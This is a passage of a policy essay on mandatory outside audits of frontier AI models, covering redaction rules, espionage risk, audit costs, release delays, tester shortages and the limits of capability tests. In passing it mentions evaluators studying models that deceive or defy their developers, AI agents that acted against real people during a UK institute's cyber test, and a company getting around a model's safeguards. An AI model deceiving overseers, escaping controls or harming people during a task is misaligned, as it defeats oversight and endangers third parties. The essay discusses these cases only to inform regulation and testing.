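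The trial also used one chip and a fairly small model, whereas the largest models would need a secure cluster of many chips. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Enclaves will probably suit fixed sets of questions best. A team trying to break a model's safeguards may change its approach every few minutes, which is awkward if both parties must approve the code before it runs. Enclaves also can't replace an auditor's interviews with Halden's staff.

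### Secrecy clauses in American law

A law also has to settle what the developer may restrict during the examination and what it may remove from the report afterwards. The answers differ considerably, even within the FRONTIER Act:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | EU evaluation by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the developer may impose | Bans on note-taking, copying or removing material; review on its premises; confidentiality terms | The same | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets | None that materially impede the evaluation |
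| What officials receive | The redacted report | Unclear, because two clauses conflict | The full report | Whatever access the evaluation needs |
| Who can ask for a review of redactions | No procedure | No procedure in the bill | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general | Not applicable |
| Protection from public disclosure | Unredacted reports and auditors' working papers are exempt | No specific exemption | Reports and supporting material given to the Under Secretary are exempt | Business secrets gathered in formal proceedings stay confidential |

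The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives IVOs a much stronger position than yearly auditors. An IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could examine, so the IVO would have to disclose that a developer had withheld important records. The IVO must also keep its supporting material for at least five years, so the developer couldn't insist that it leave everything behind. A yearly auditor has neither protection, and might have no papers to defend itself with if someone later accused it of missing an obvious breach.

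The clause on IVOs, though, allows limits that protect trade secrets and confidential business information but doesn't mention cybersecurity, national security or public safety, all of which appear in the clause on yearly auditors. On a literal reading, Halden could restrict a yearly auditor's notes about a pathogen because they were dangerous, but could restrict an IVO's notes only if they also contained a business secret. This looks like a drafting mistake, since IVOs are likely to see the more dangerous material.

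Developers would publish redacted versions of both reports. They could remove trade secrets, details of their cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", and anything that threatened public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify each removal. If an official thought a redaction in an IVO report went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report in private. A developer that redacted too much could face the bill's daily fines. The IVO, which knows best what the developer removed, would have no right to request a review.

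The bill contradicts itself about the yearly audit. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should choose the unredacted copy, because an official can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

The Illinois General Assembly chose the weaker option. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive only the redacted audit report, even if they ask for more, so they may know no more than a reader of the company's website. The act exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests if officials obtain them, perhaps through an investigation, but gives officials no routine right to them. It also gives auditors access only to "materials", whereas the FRONTIER Act also gives them access to staff and systems.

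The FRONTIER Act's exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers IVO material given to the Under Secretary, but not yearly audits or incident reports. A developer would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information to protect those. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive IVO reports, and the federal exemption wouldn't apply to requests under state public-records laws. The exemption also wouldn't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce a report in a lawsuit.

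### The European approach

EU rules give the developer much less control over access when the AI Office evaluates a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission set the terms of access. Those terms can include access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's employees have.

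The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. This stops the provider from learning the tests and preparing for them. But Charnock and colleagues recommend logging what outsiders do on a company's systems, and without logs a provider may be unable to tell whether an evaluator copied something. As a compromise, the Commission could keep the log and show it to the provider only after a suspected leak.

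Under the regulation, the Commission must assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss them if they fail to protect confidential information. The FRONTIER Act's listed licensing requirements for IVOs cover independence, methods and technical qualifications, but include no equivalent security requirement. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation, but Congress would do better to write it into the bill.

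The EU also has a partial answer to the problem that people remember the secrets they see. A provider facing a fine can see the evidence against it, and some of it may contain other companies' secrets. The Commission generally shows the unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass them on. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents. Legislators could apply a similar rule to auditors.

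The Code of Practice has separate rules for tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as requiring outside evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. In the code's text, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards on request. They publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove "sensitive commercial information" from it, which is a looser test than trade secrecy. The AI Office may therefore see far more than its counterpart in Illinois, though the public sees less than it would there.

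### Redaction and bad news

Supporters of a mandate have their own complaint, that rules written to protect secrets also let developers hide embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and that the public record rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative result.

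Recent disputes show how hard it is to tell whether a redaction is justified. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study may have been justified, but readers had to take both organisations' word for it. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from the report on the Hugging Face break-in, a right broad enough to cover almost any new finding. No public official had the job of checking either company's redactions.

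The FRONTIER Act would put an official in that position for IVO reports, which is an improvement. But allowing developers to redact "risk-prevention mechanisms" is risky. If an IVO discovered that Halden's biology filter didn't work, that finding would be about a risk-prevention mechanism, and Halden could argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing it would help attackers. Illinois doesn't list this ground for redaction, although a developer there could often make the same argument under public safety.

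The public would then depend on the developer's own summary of the findings. Illinois forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, which should cover a summary that described a failed audit as a pass. The FRONTIER Act's ban on misleading the public applies to reports on new models, and the bill doesn't expressly extend it to audit summaries.

A better rule would allow developers to redact evidence but not the overall conclusion. The public version could state, in the auditor's own words, that Halden's safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate, without explaining how to get around them. If even that would invite attacks, the regulator could approve a short delay while Halden fixed the filter. This rule would protect nearly everything developers have good reason to keep secret and make it much harder for them to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

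### Classified findings and espionage

Some findings may be too sensitive even for a confidential report to the company. If a test showed that a model could find flaws in military computer systems, the government might classify the result, and the developer's engineers might need security clearances to read it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discuss this problem in response to a proposal for an industry-funded body that would test models before release. Nguyen was previously the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. They warn that if too much becomes secret, the testing body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies, but if it avoids sensitive subjects, the United States might learn from an adversary what a model can do.

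They propose three tiers: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for people with clearance. They would also have a small cleared group use government intelligence to improve the tests, but not to write them. They want all this in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. The FRONTIER Act provides a classified annex only for notices to Congress about emergency orders, not for IVO reports, although the regulations must include a secure way to submit those reports. A developer that released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could also postpone its public report, as long as the Under Secretary received it.

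Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, because a spy who broke into it might learn about the whole industry at once. Some of this risk would exist without a mandate, since METR and the government institutes already work with several developers under voluntary agreements. But a mandate would increase it, especially under the FRONTIER Act, where the Under Secretary would receive every full IVO report and could ask for the supporting material.

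The safest response is to collect less in one place. Testers can leave weights and training data with the developer, and regulators can hold conclusions centrally but read the most sensitive evidence on site. This conflicts with the need to preserve evidence, because the five years of supporting material that would let an IVO defend its conclusions would also be worth stealing. Congress could require the developer to store the most dangerous parts in a sealed archive that neither the developer nor the IVO could alter alone. Investigators could then recover them without the IVO keeping a copy.

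## The cost and delay objection

Screened auditors, secure rooms and sealed archives cost money, and the developer would pay for most of them. Opponents of mandatory testing argue that compliance takes money and staff away from research, and that waiting for a test lets competitors catch up.

### Who objects

Trade associations led the opposition to the Illinois bill. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, which represents internet companies, that compliance spending takes money away from AI capabilities and safety research. Bos predicted that undefined audit costs would deter investors, hurt start-ups most and drive development to other states. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, asked the governor to veto the bill and wanted Illinois to first study whether audits were feasible, as Virginia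 is doing. CTA (2026), the consumer electronics association, wanted lawmakers to wait for results from California and New York. It also objected that the bill put the same duties on low-risk models as on dangerous ones. None of the three estimated what an audit would cost.

The companies that would pay for the audits were less hostile. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. TechNet, a network of technology executives, had criticised the Illinois audits but welcomed the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in July because the group wants a single federal framework. NetChoice opposed audits more consistently. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier federal draft,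 though mainly over trade secrets.

Industry opposition had more effect elsewhere. CSIS links it to the removal of requirements for outside testing from the New York and California bills. In Europe, companies argued that the Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act by asking for outside evaluators, and the final code included exceptions.

### Published cost figures

In comments to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that such costs are modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

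Some much larger percentages come from Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. These estimates come from studies of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and don't apply to frontier models. Much of the expense is a quality management system, which the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put at about €330,000. That is a lot for a small firm with one product, but very little for a company that spends a billion on a model. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistics office estimated similar costs for high-risk systems, about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that.

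The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated costs for general-purpose models under a stricter draft of the act than the final version. It assumed that a developer would add five staff for at least three months to run internal tests, pay for an outside evaluation (including a second attempt after failing the first) and write the documentation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, including €410,000 for the outside evaluation. This was 0.07% of an investment of roughly €2 billion.

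The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and two of its choices make the burden look lighter. Its investment figure includes chips that could also train later models. It priced outside evaluation as if the market were mature and the procedures routine, but evaluators today often have to invent their tests.

Staff budgets are a better guide to what skilled outsiders cost now. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, but it employs the kind of people who might. Fortune (2026) reported that it was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. In May 2026, the think tank IFP estimated the cost of a larger CAISI using about $350,000 for each technical employee. It set computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

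A government evaluator would be a separate expense. IFP estimated that CAISI, which then had about $15 million a year, would need $84 million to do everything the administration had asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a more ambitious version costing $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Even if five large developers had to split IFP's $84 million, each would pay about $17 million a year.

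### A worked example

Suppose Halden has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold used in California and Illinois, and compare it with one of the largest developers, here called the giant. The following figures are all assumptions:

- Halden earns $500 million a year and spends $150 million on training. That would buy roughly one run of 10^26 operations, if H100 chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 40% of their peak speed.
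- The giant earns $50 billion and spends $10 billion on training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a projection of about $10 billion for the generation of models after 2024's.
- A year of one person's work costs $700,000, whether they work for the auditor or the developer. This is AVERI's figure plus about half again for profit and higher pay.
- A yearly compliance audit takes two person-years of auditors' time at Halden and eight at the giant. The developer's own staff spend one and a half times as long on it.
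- A fuller regime adds outside model testing and adequacy assessments all year round. Halden hosts six full-time outsiders, as many as METR has at Anthropic, and the giant hosts thirty. Each outsider takes up the time of one employee.
- Under the fuller regime, computing adds 8% to all these staff costs, following IFP's ratio.

| | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Share of training spending |
|---|---|---|---|
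| Halden, compliance audit only | $3.5 million | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Halden, fuller regime | $12.9 million | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| Giant, compliance audit only | $14 million | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Giant, fuller regime | $60.5 million | 0.12% | 0.6% |

These costs are trivial for the giant, and they would still be small if the assumptions were too low by a factor of five. The fuller regime would be a significant expense for Halden, costing as much as a twelfth of its training budget, but no American law or bill would impose such a regime on a company of its size. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue.

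The assumption about computing is the weakest, because a test in which an AI agent works for days can use far more computing than a list of questions. If computing cost as much as all the staff, Halden's bill for the fuller regime would rise to about $24 million, or 4.8% of revenue, but the giant's bill would still be only 0.2% of its revenue. On the other hand, the table includes all the work as a new cost, although large developers already pay for some outside testing.

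Financial audits also cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving* found that American companies with revenues of $1–5 billion pay 0.116% of revenue in audit fees, while those above $5 billion pay 0.057%. At the higher rate, Halden would pay its accountants about $580,000, less than half of the $1.4 million assumed for its safety auditors. FERF also found that at least one company had cut its fee by 25–30% by inviting other firms to bid. Halden could do that only if several qualified firms wanted the work.

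### How long a release would wait

If a new model would raise the giant's revenue by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $417 million in sales, nearly seven times the yearly cost of the fuller regime. The same delay would cost Halden about $4 million, less than a third of what the fuller regime would cost it. Large developers therefore have good reason to care more about the timing of tests than about fees, and the timing depends heavily on how the law is written.

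A fixed review window, such as the thirty days proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, at least lets a developer plan. The developer can bring in testers while its own staff finish their checks and prepare the launch, so the delay may be much shorter than thirty days. A developer that gives outsiders the EU code's 20 business days before its European release would lose little extra time by letting American testers work at the same time. But thirty days would be too long for a minor update and might be too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities.

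OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems the better default, provided that the agency can't keep renewing the extension.

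Days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a much stronger release gate, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. Such a rule has no natural limit on delay. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for a release gate but concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release models every few months. Sexton would make each decision time-bound and reversible, and give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Early access would remove one of the worst harms of waiting, since defenders could start fixing software before attackers got the model.

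Periodic audits, like those in Illinois, don't require developers to hold a release. Halden could launch a model the day before its auditor arrived. The only delay would come from engineers answering questions when they might have been finishing the product. However, an auditor may discover a problem months after customers start using the model. This is tolerable for a closed model, which the developer can fix or withdraw.

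Having no formal process can also cause delays. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order on Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton reports that officials acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Mandatory testing might not have found that flaw, but a law could have set out who would decide, on what evidence and by when.

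### What a month costs when models improve quickly

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. If every release came a month late, the longest tasks that customers' models could complete would be about 16% shorter at any given time than they would be without the delay. The gap would stay at 16% because the delays wouldn't add up. Developers could also keep using the new model internally during the review, so their research needn't slow down. But this also means that a release gate does little about the risks of internal use.

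Fast progress also makes an untested release riskier, because each new model differs more from the last one that outsiders examined. The giant's $417 million is a rough estimate of the cost of a month's delay, although customers would lose something too. At that cost, the review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.42 percentage points. For a $1 billion disaster, the usual American threshold for catastrophic risk, it would have to cut the chance by 42 points, which is hardly plausible. A month's wait is therefore easy to defend for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but not for a slightly cheaper version of an existing chatbot.

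OpenAI's blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and the EU code exempts models similar to ones already tested. Either approach would avoid much of the delay while keeping the most valuable tests.

### Rivals that are not bound

Bos's warning that development will leave Illinois is unconvincing. The leading American developers already have their headquarters in other states, and moving a laboratory wouldn't help a company that still wanted customers in Illinois.

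Competition from abroad is a more serious worry. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and has no American office could ignore an American testing law. But Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A thirty-day testing window would shorten that lead in released products by about a sixth, and the loss would not accumulate with each release. The lead in developers' internal capabilities would be largely unaffected. Rivals that train their models on the outputs of American ones would also have to wait.

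If a review took six months, foreign customers could by then download something comparable. The competition argument therefore strongly supports a firm time limit, but it's a poor reason to oppose yearly audits, which cost the largest developers almost nothing and don't delay their products.

### The same work several times over

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. NetChoice (2026) complained in its veto request that Illinois goes materially further than California and New York. A critic named Kudon objected in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year of such laws.

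Developers don't yet face overlapping audits because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, neither California nor New York requires an audit. The overlap so far is mostly in paperwork. According to deadlines compared by CSIS, a developer that suffered a serious security breach might have 72 hours to report it in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California and Illinois. Even if it worked to the shortest deadline, its lawyers would still have to check whether the breach met each law's definition of an incident. The EU's longer list of risks also means more assessments, and developers there must keep compliance documents for ten years, while American bills generally require them to be kept for the life of the model plus five years.

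Audits could overlap later. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require them, and New York's pending S. 10373 would add a yearly audit to the state's existing law. If all three states accepted the same report, the second and third audits would cost Halden very little. If each state insisted on its own auditor and format, Halden might pay $10.5 million a year, or 2.1% of its revenue, for three firms to check much the same records.

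States could avoid duplicate audits by recognising each other's. OpenAI's blueprint proposes common standards so that one audit can count in several places, but it also proposes that federal law override the states' frontier safety rules. Mutual recognition would save most of the money without overriding those rules. Khan points out that common standards have a drawback, because industry would have only one set of rules to influence.

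### Small and open-weight developers

The claim that mandates protect large companies from competition has some basis, since Halden would spend 25 times as large a share of its revenue on an audit as the giant would. But most small companies would pay nothing. The start-ups in Bos's testimony would have to earn more than $500 million a year before the Illinois audit applied to them. In a coalition letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules would hit small businesses hardest, but many of those businesses use AI tools and don't train frontier models.

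Khan makes a better argument, comparing audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. How much that matters depends on the threshold. For a start-up that had spent $2 billion over three years and earned $60 million a year, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, at Halden's price of $3.5 million, would equal nearly 6% of yearly revenue but only about 0.5% of yearly spending. That is unlikely to deter investors who can supply $2 billion.

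Michigan's thresholds are stricter, with no revenue test. They would cover a developer that had spent $100 million on computing in a year, including more than $5 million on the model in question. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure is aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1. For a developer that spent $100 million, the same audit would cost 3.5% of its computing budget.

Every exemption for small firms leaves some risk uncovered. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Legislators could cover smaller models at a bearable cost by having a public body pay for a short test of any model that looked unusually capable, whatever its developer's size.

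Large companies could also gain an advantage by helping to write the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers. Khan warns that this would let industry decide in practice what counts as dangerous, and the companies with the most staff to send to meetings would probably have the most say. Exempting small companies from fees does nothing about this. Publishing the methods and inviting outside criticism before adopting them would help.

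Unlike other developers, open-weight developers can't withdraw a model if a yearly audit finds a danger after release. OpenAI's deadline rule would be particularly risky for their models, since the evaluator might run out of time on one that helps with weapons. For a very capable open-weight model, the law should let the evaluator finish, within a strict upper time limit.

That would burden open-weight developers. Their testers also have to consider what other people could do by retraining the model, which takes more work than testing a fixed product. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue to pay for this work. CTA complained that the Illinois bill didn't make clear who is liable when users modify a model, which matters most to these companies. If American rules made open releases too expensive, users might turn to Chinese models that nobody had tested under American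 law. A gate limited to models clearly more capable than those people can already download would avoid most of this harm, because holding back a weaker model protects almost nobody.

### Savings for buyers and insurers

Supporters of audits reply that trusted testing would save other people money. A hospital choosing between two models can't easily test either for dangerous flaws, and a hundred hospitals each trying to do so would waste much effort. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for audits. They also point to product testing, where companies pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification when customers avoid uncertified products.

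An audit might also protect careful developers from the mistakes of careless ones. After the 2008 milk scandal in China, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. A comparable AI disaster could cost a large developer far more than $60 million in lost business.

But there is almost no direct evidence for such savings in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues cite a proposed insurance standard from the AI Underwriting Company, but no record of lower premiums or fewer claims. Fortune reports that the company helps fund AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded, so the company and Brundage both have an interest in the idea. Brundage and colleagues accept that a mandate could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety. They recommend starting with government purchasing, where agencies would buy only audited models for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

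Even if the savings are real, they are a better argument for voluntary audits than for compulsory ones, because a developer whose customers wanted an audit would buy one without being required to. The case for compulsory audits must rest on harm to people who are neither the developer's customers nor its insurers. Some developers sell almost nothing, so customers can't push them to get audited. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise releasing products.

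## The objection that testers are too few and tests too weak

A developer with $60 million a year to spend on outside testing still has to find people who can do it. Critics of a mandate worry that there are too few competent testers to examine every company the law covers, and that the tests may be so poor that more testers would only produce more unreliable reports. Money and a few years' notice should ease the shortage of testers. Improving the tests is harder, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the things a regulator would most like to know. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

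### The testers available now

Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI use at least six private outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. Developers also use testers they don't name. The named evaluators' expertise is a rather poor match for the risks in the statutes. METR, Apollo and Transluce concentrate on models that might deceive or defy their developers. Only SecureBio specialises in biological threats, and none of the six specialises in chemical or nuclear weapons. Government institutes fill some of the gaps, especially in cybersecurity.

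The specialist testing organisations are also small. METR had only about 35 staff in 2026, and six of its people now work at Anthropic. Low pay doesn't explain the shortage, since METR's job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers between $286,000 and $503,000. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes measurements of new models, that limited capacity may make it skip some releases.

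*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 "system cards", the reports developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card, and the same few organisations appeared repeatedly. The true number of outside tests may be higher, since developers don't disclose all of them.

With so few testers, one accident can remove much of the capacity for testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. If the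 law had required AISI's cyber test before release, officials would have had to delay new models for weeks or waive the test.

### The work that laws would create

Suppose the law covers five companies the size of the giant in the earlier cost example and five the size of Halden. On that example's assumptions, yearly compliance audits would take eight person-years at each giant and two at each smaller company. Adequacy assessments and year-round model testing would require another thirty outsiders at each giant.

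Testing before release, as in the EU's Code of Practice, needs a separate estimate. If 30 models a year each need outside testing for four risks, and three people spend 20 business days on each risk, the work comes to 7,200 person-days a year, or about 31 person-years.

| Work | Rough yearly demand | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audits, as in Illinois | 50 person-years | Accountancy and consultancy firms, with some technical help |
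| Tests before release, as in the EU code | 31 person-years, plus the time to build the tests | A few specialist organisations and government institutes |
| Adequacy assessments and year-round testing of the largest developers | 150 people | Nobody at that scale |

The shortage is therefore a weak objection to the Illinois law. Checking whether Halden's board signed off a release is ordinary audit work, and the large accountancy firms could find 50 people for it without much trouble. The shortage is a much stronger objection to the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act. The 150 people in the table would be more than four times METR's staff, and they would need to know enough about weapons, computer security and machine learning to tell a developer that its precautions are inadequate.

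Hiring beginners wouldn't fill that gap quickly, because much of the work is still devising new tests. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, an evaluator named Chowdhury describes a car-industry client worried that an AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so the evaluators had to build a test for it. A junior AI evaluator may therefore lack the kind of checklist that a junior accountant can get from a senior colleague and follow in the first week.

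### Whether a mandate would create supply

Supporters of a mandate reply that testers are scarce because few people have to hire them. A firm has little incentive to train thirty biosecurity evaluators for a market that may never exist, but a statute with a start date gives it a reason to. American financial auditing grew this way after federal laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for companies selling shares to the public. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise drew the large accountancy firms into auditing online platforms.

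Both precedents show that a mandate brings in auditors, but they are less reassuring about the quality of the audits. When Congress acted in the 1930s, accountancy was an established profession, licensed in New York since 1896, and accountants already knew how to check a bank balance or count warehouse stock. The platform auditors had no comparable methods for judging social harm, and frontier AI is closer to their case. If any signed report satisfies the law, a careful firm that spends six months on an audit will struggle to compete with one that spends three weeks.

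Accreditation is the usual remedy, but accreditors must first know what good testing looks like. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as "nascent". New York's pending bill would let verifiers work without accreditation until 2029. The FRONTIER Act would give officials only 180 days to write licensing rules for a profession that hasn't agreed on its methods.

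Lax licensing rules would give weak auditors official approval, but strict ones could leave developers waiting for the few auditors who qualify. The EU had roughly this second problem when it tightened its requirements for the bodies that certify medical devices. Too few of them qualified in time to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years.

A licensing body could solve part of this problem by giving applicants a model in which its own staff had planted a dangerous ability or a faulty safeguard, and seeing who found it. This would measure skill directly, even while experts still disagreed about method, and the body could plant something new each year. The test would work less well for people who judge a company's overall safety argument.

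Standards will take longer. The UK's AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers and others on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it isn't trying to make anything compulsory. Until such standards exist, legislators would do better to start with compliance audits, which existing firms can do, and add adequacy assessments as qualified assessors become available.

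### Why failing to find a danger proves little

Imagine that testers ask Halden's latest model 20 times to complete a dangerous task, and it fails every time. This sounds reassuring, but if the attempts are independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. (If the rate were 14%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 5%.)

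Testers are even more likely to miss rarer successes. If the model succeeds once in every 100 attempts on average, testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough for some tasks, such as breaking into a network.

More attempts would narrow this uncertainty, but they wouldn't correct for poor testing. A test result depends on the tester's skill, software and patience as well as on the model. Halden's model might fail because the testers gave it no search tool, phrased the task poorly, or stopped after an hour when a criminal would have continued for a week. The arithmetic above accounts only for chance, so the real uncertainty is larger.

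Making tests safer can also make them less realistic. The UK institute had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. The tighter controls that followed the incident were necessary, but a model without the open internet may perform worse in the test than it would for a criminal. Better simulated networks could close some of that gap, but building them would take time and skilled staff.

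AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are particularly hard to test. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that agents can encounter an enormous number of situations and that there is no settled way to test them. A tester has to judge the whole sequence of actions, including what the agent does when something unexpected happens halfway through.

### When models outgrow the tests

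Benchmarks also "saturate" when the best models pass nearly every task, so scores no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. METR's "time horizon" is a good example because outsiders have examined it closely. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

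METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The best models soon reached the top of that range. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the central figure literally because there were few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human time for many of these instead of measuring it.

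When a test is nearly saturated, small choices by the analyst matter more. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

METR then built longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 100-hour tasks by the following June, and a test that took a year to design could be out of date before anyone used it.

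The second half of the title, "and are getting harder to measure", refers to a problem that longer tasks don't solve. A computer can check whether a program works, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good, and they disagree. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

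More access doesn't remove this difficulty. In its October study of research speed at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it had to redact could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

#### How far off a good measurement can be

Two reanalyses give some idea of the error in METR's figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

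A factor of 2.3 would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. AI is plainly improving quickly despite this uncertainty. But if a law imposes extra duties on models above 24 hours, a developer could use sound statistics to dispute the result.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another problem by reanalysing data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take half an hour, but after that difficulty rises steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who treated the two as equal steps towards danger would misjudge how fast a model was approaching a threshold.

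Fithian and ErnestScribbler could do this work because METR publishes its code and data. Tests of dangerous biology rarely get this scrutiny, since publishing the questions would help people who want to cause harm and let developers train on the answers. These tests may have errors just as large that are much harder for outsiders to find.

#### Test scores and real work

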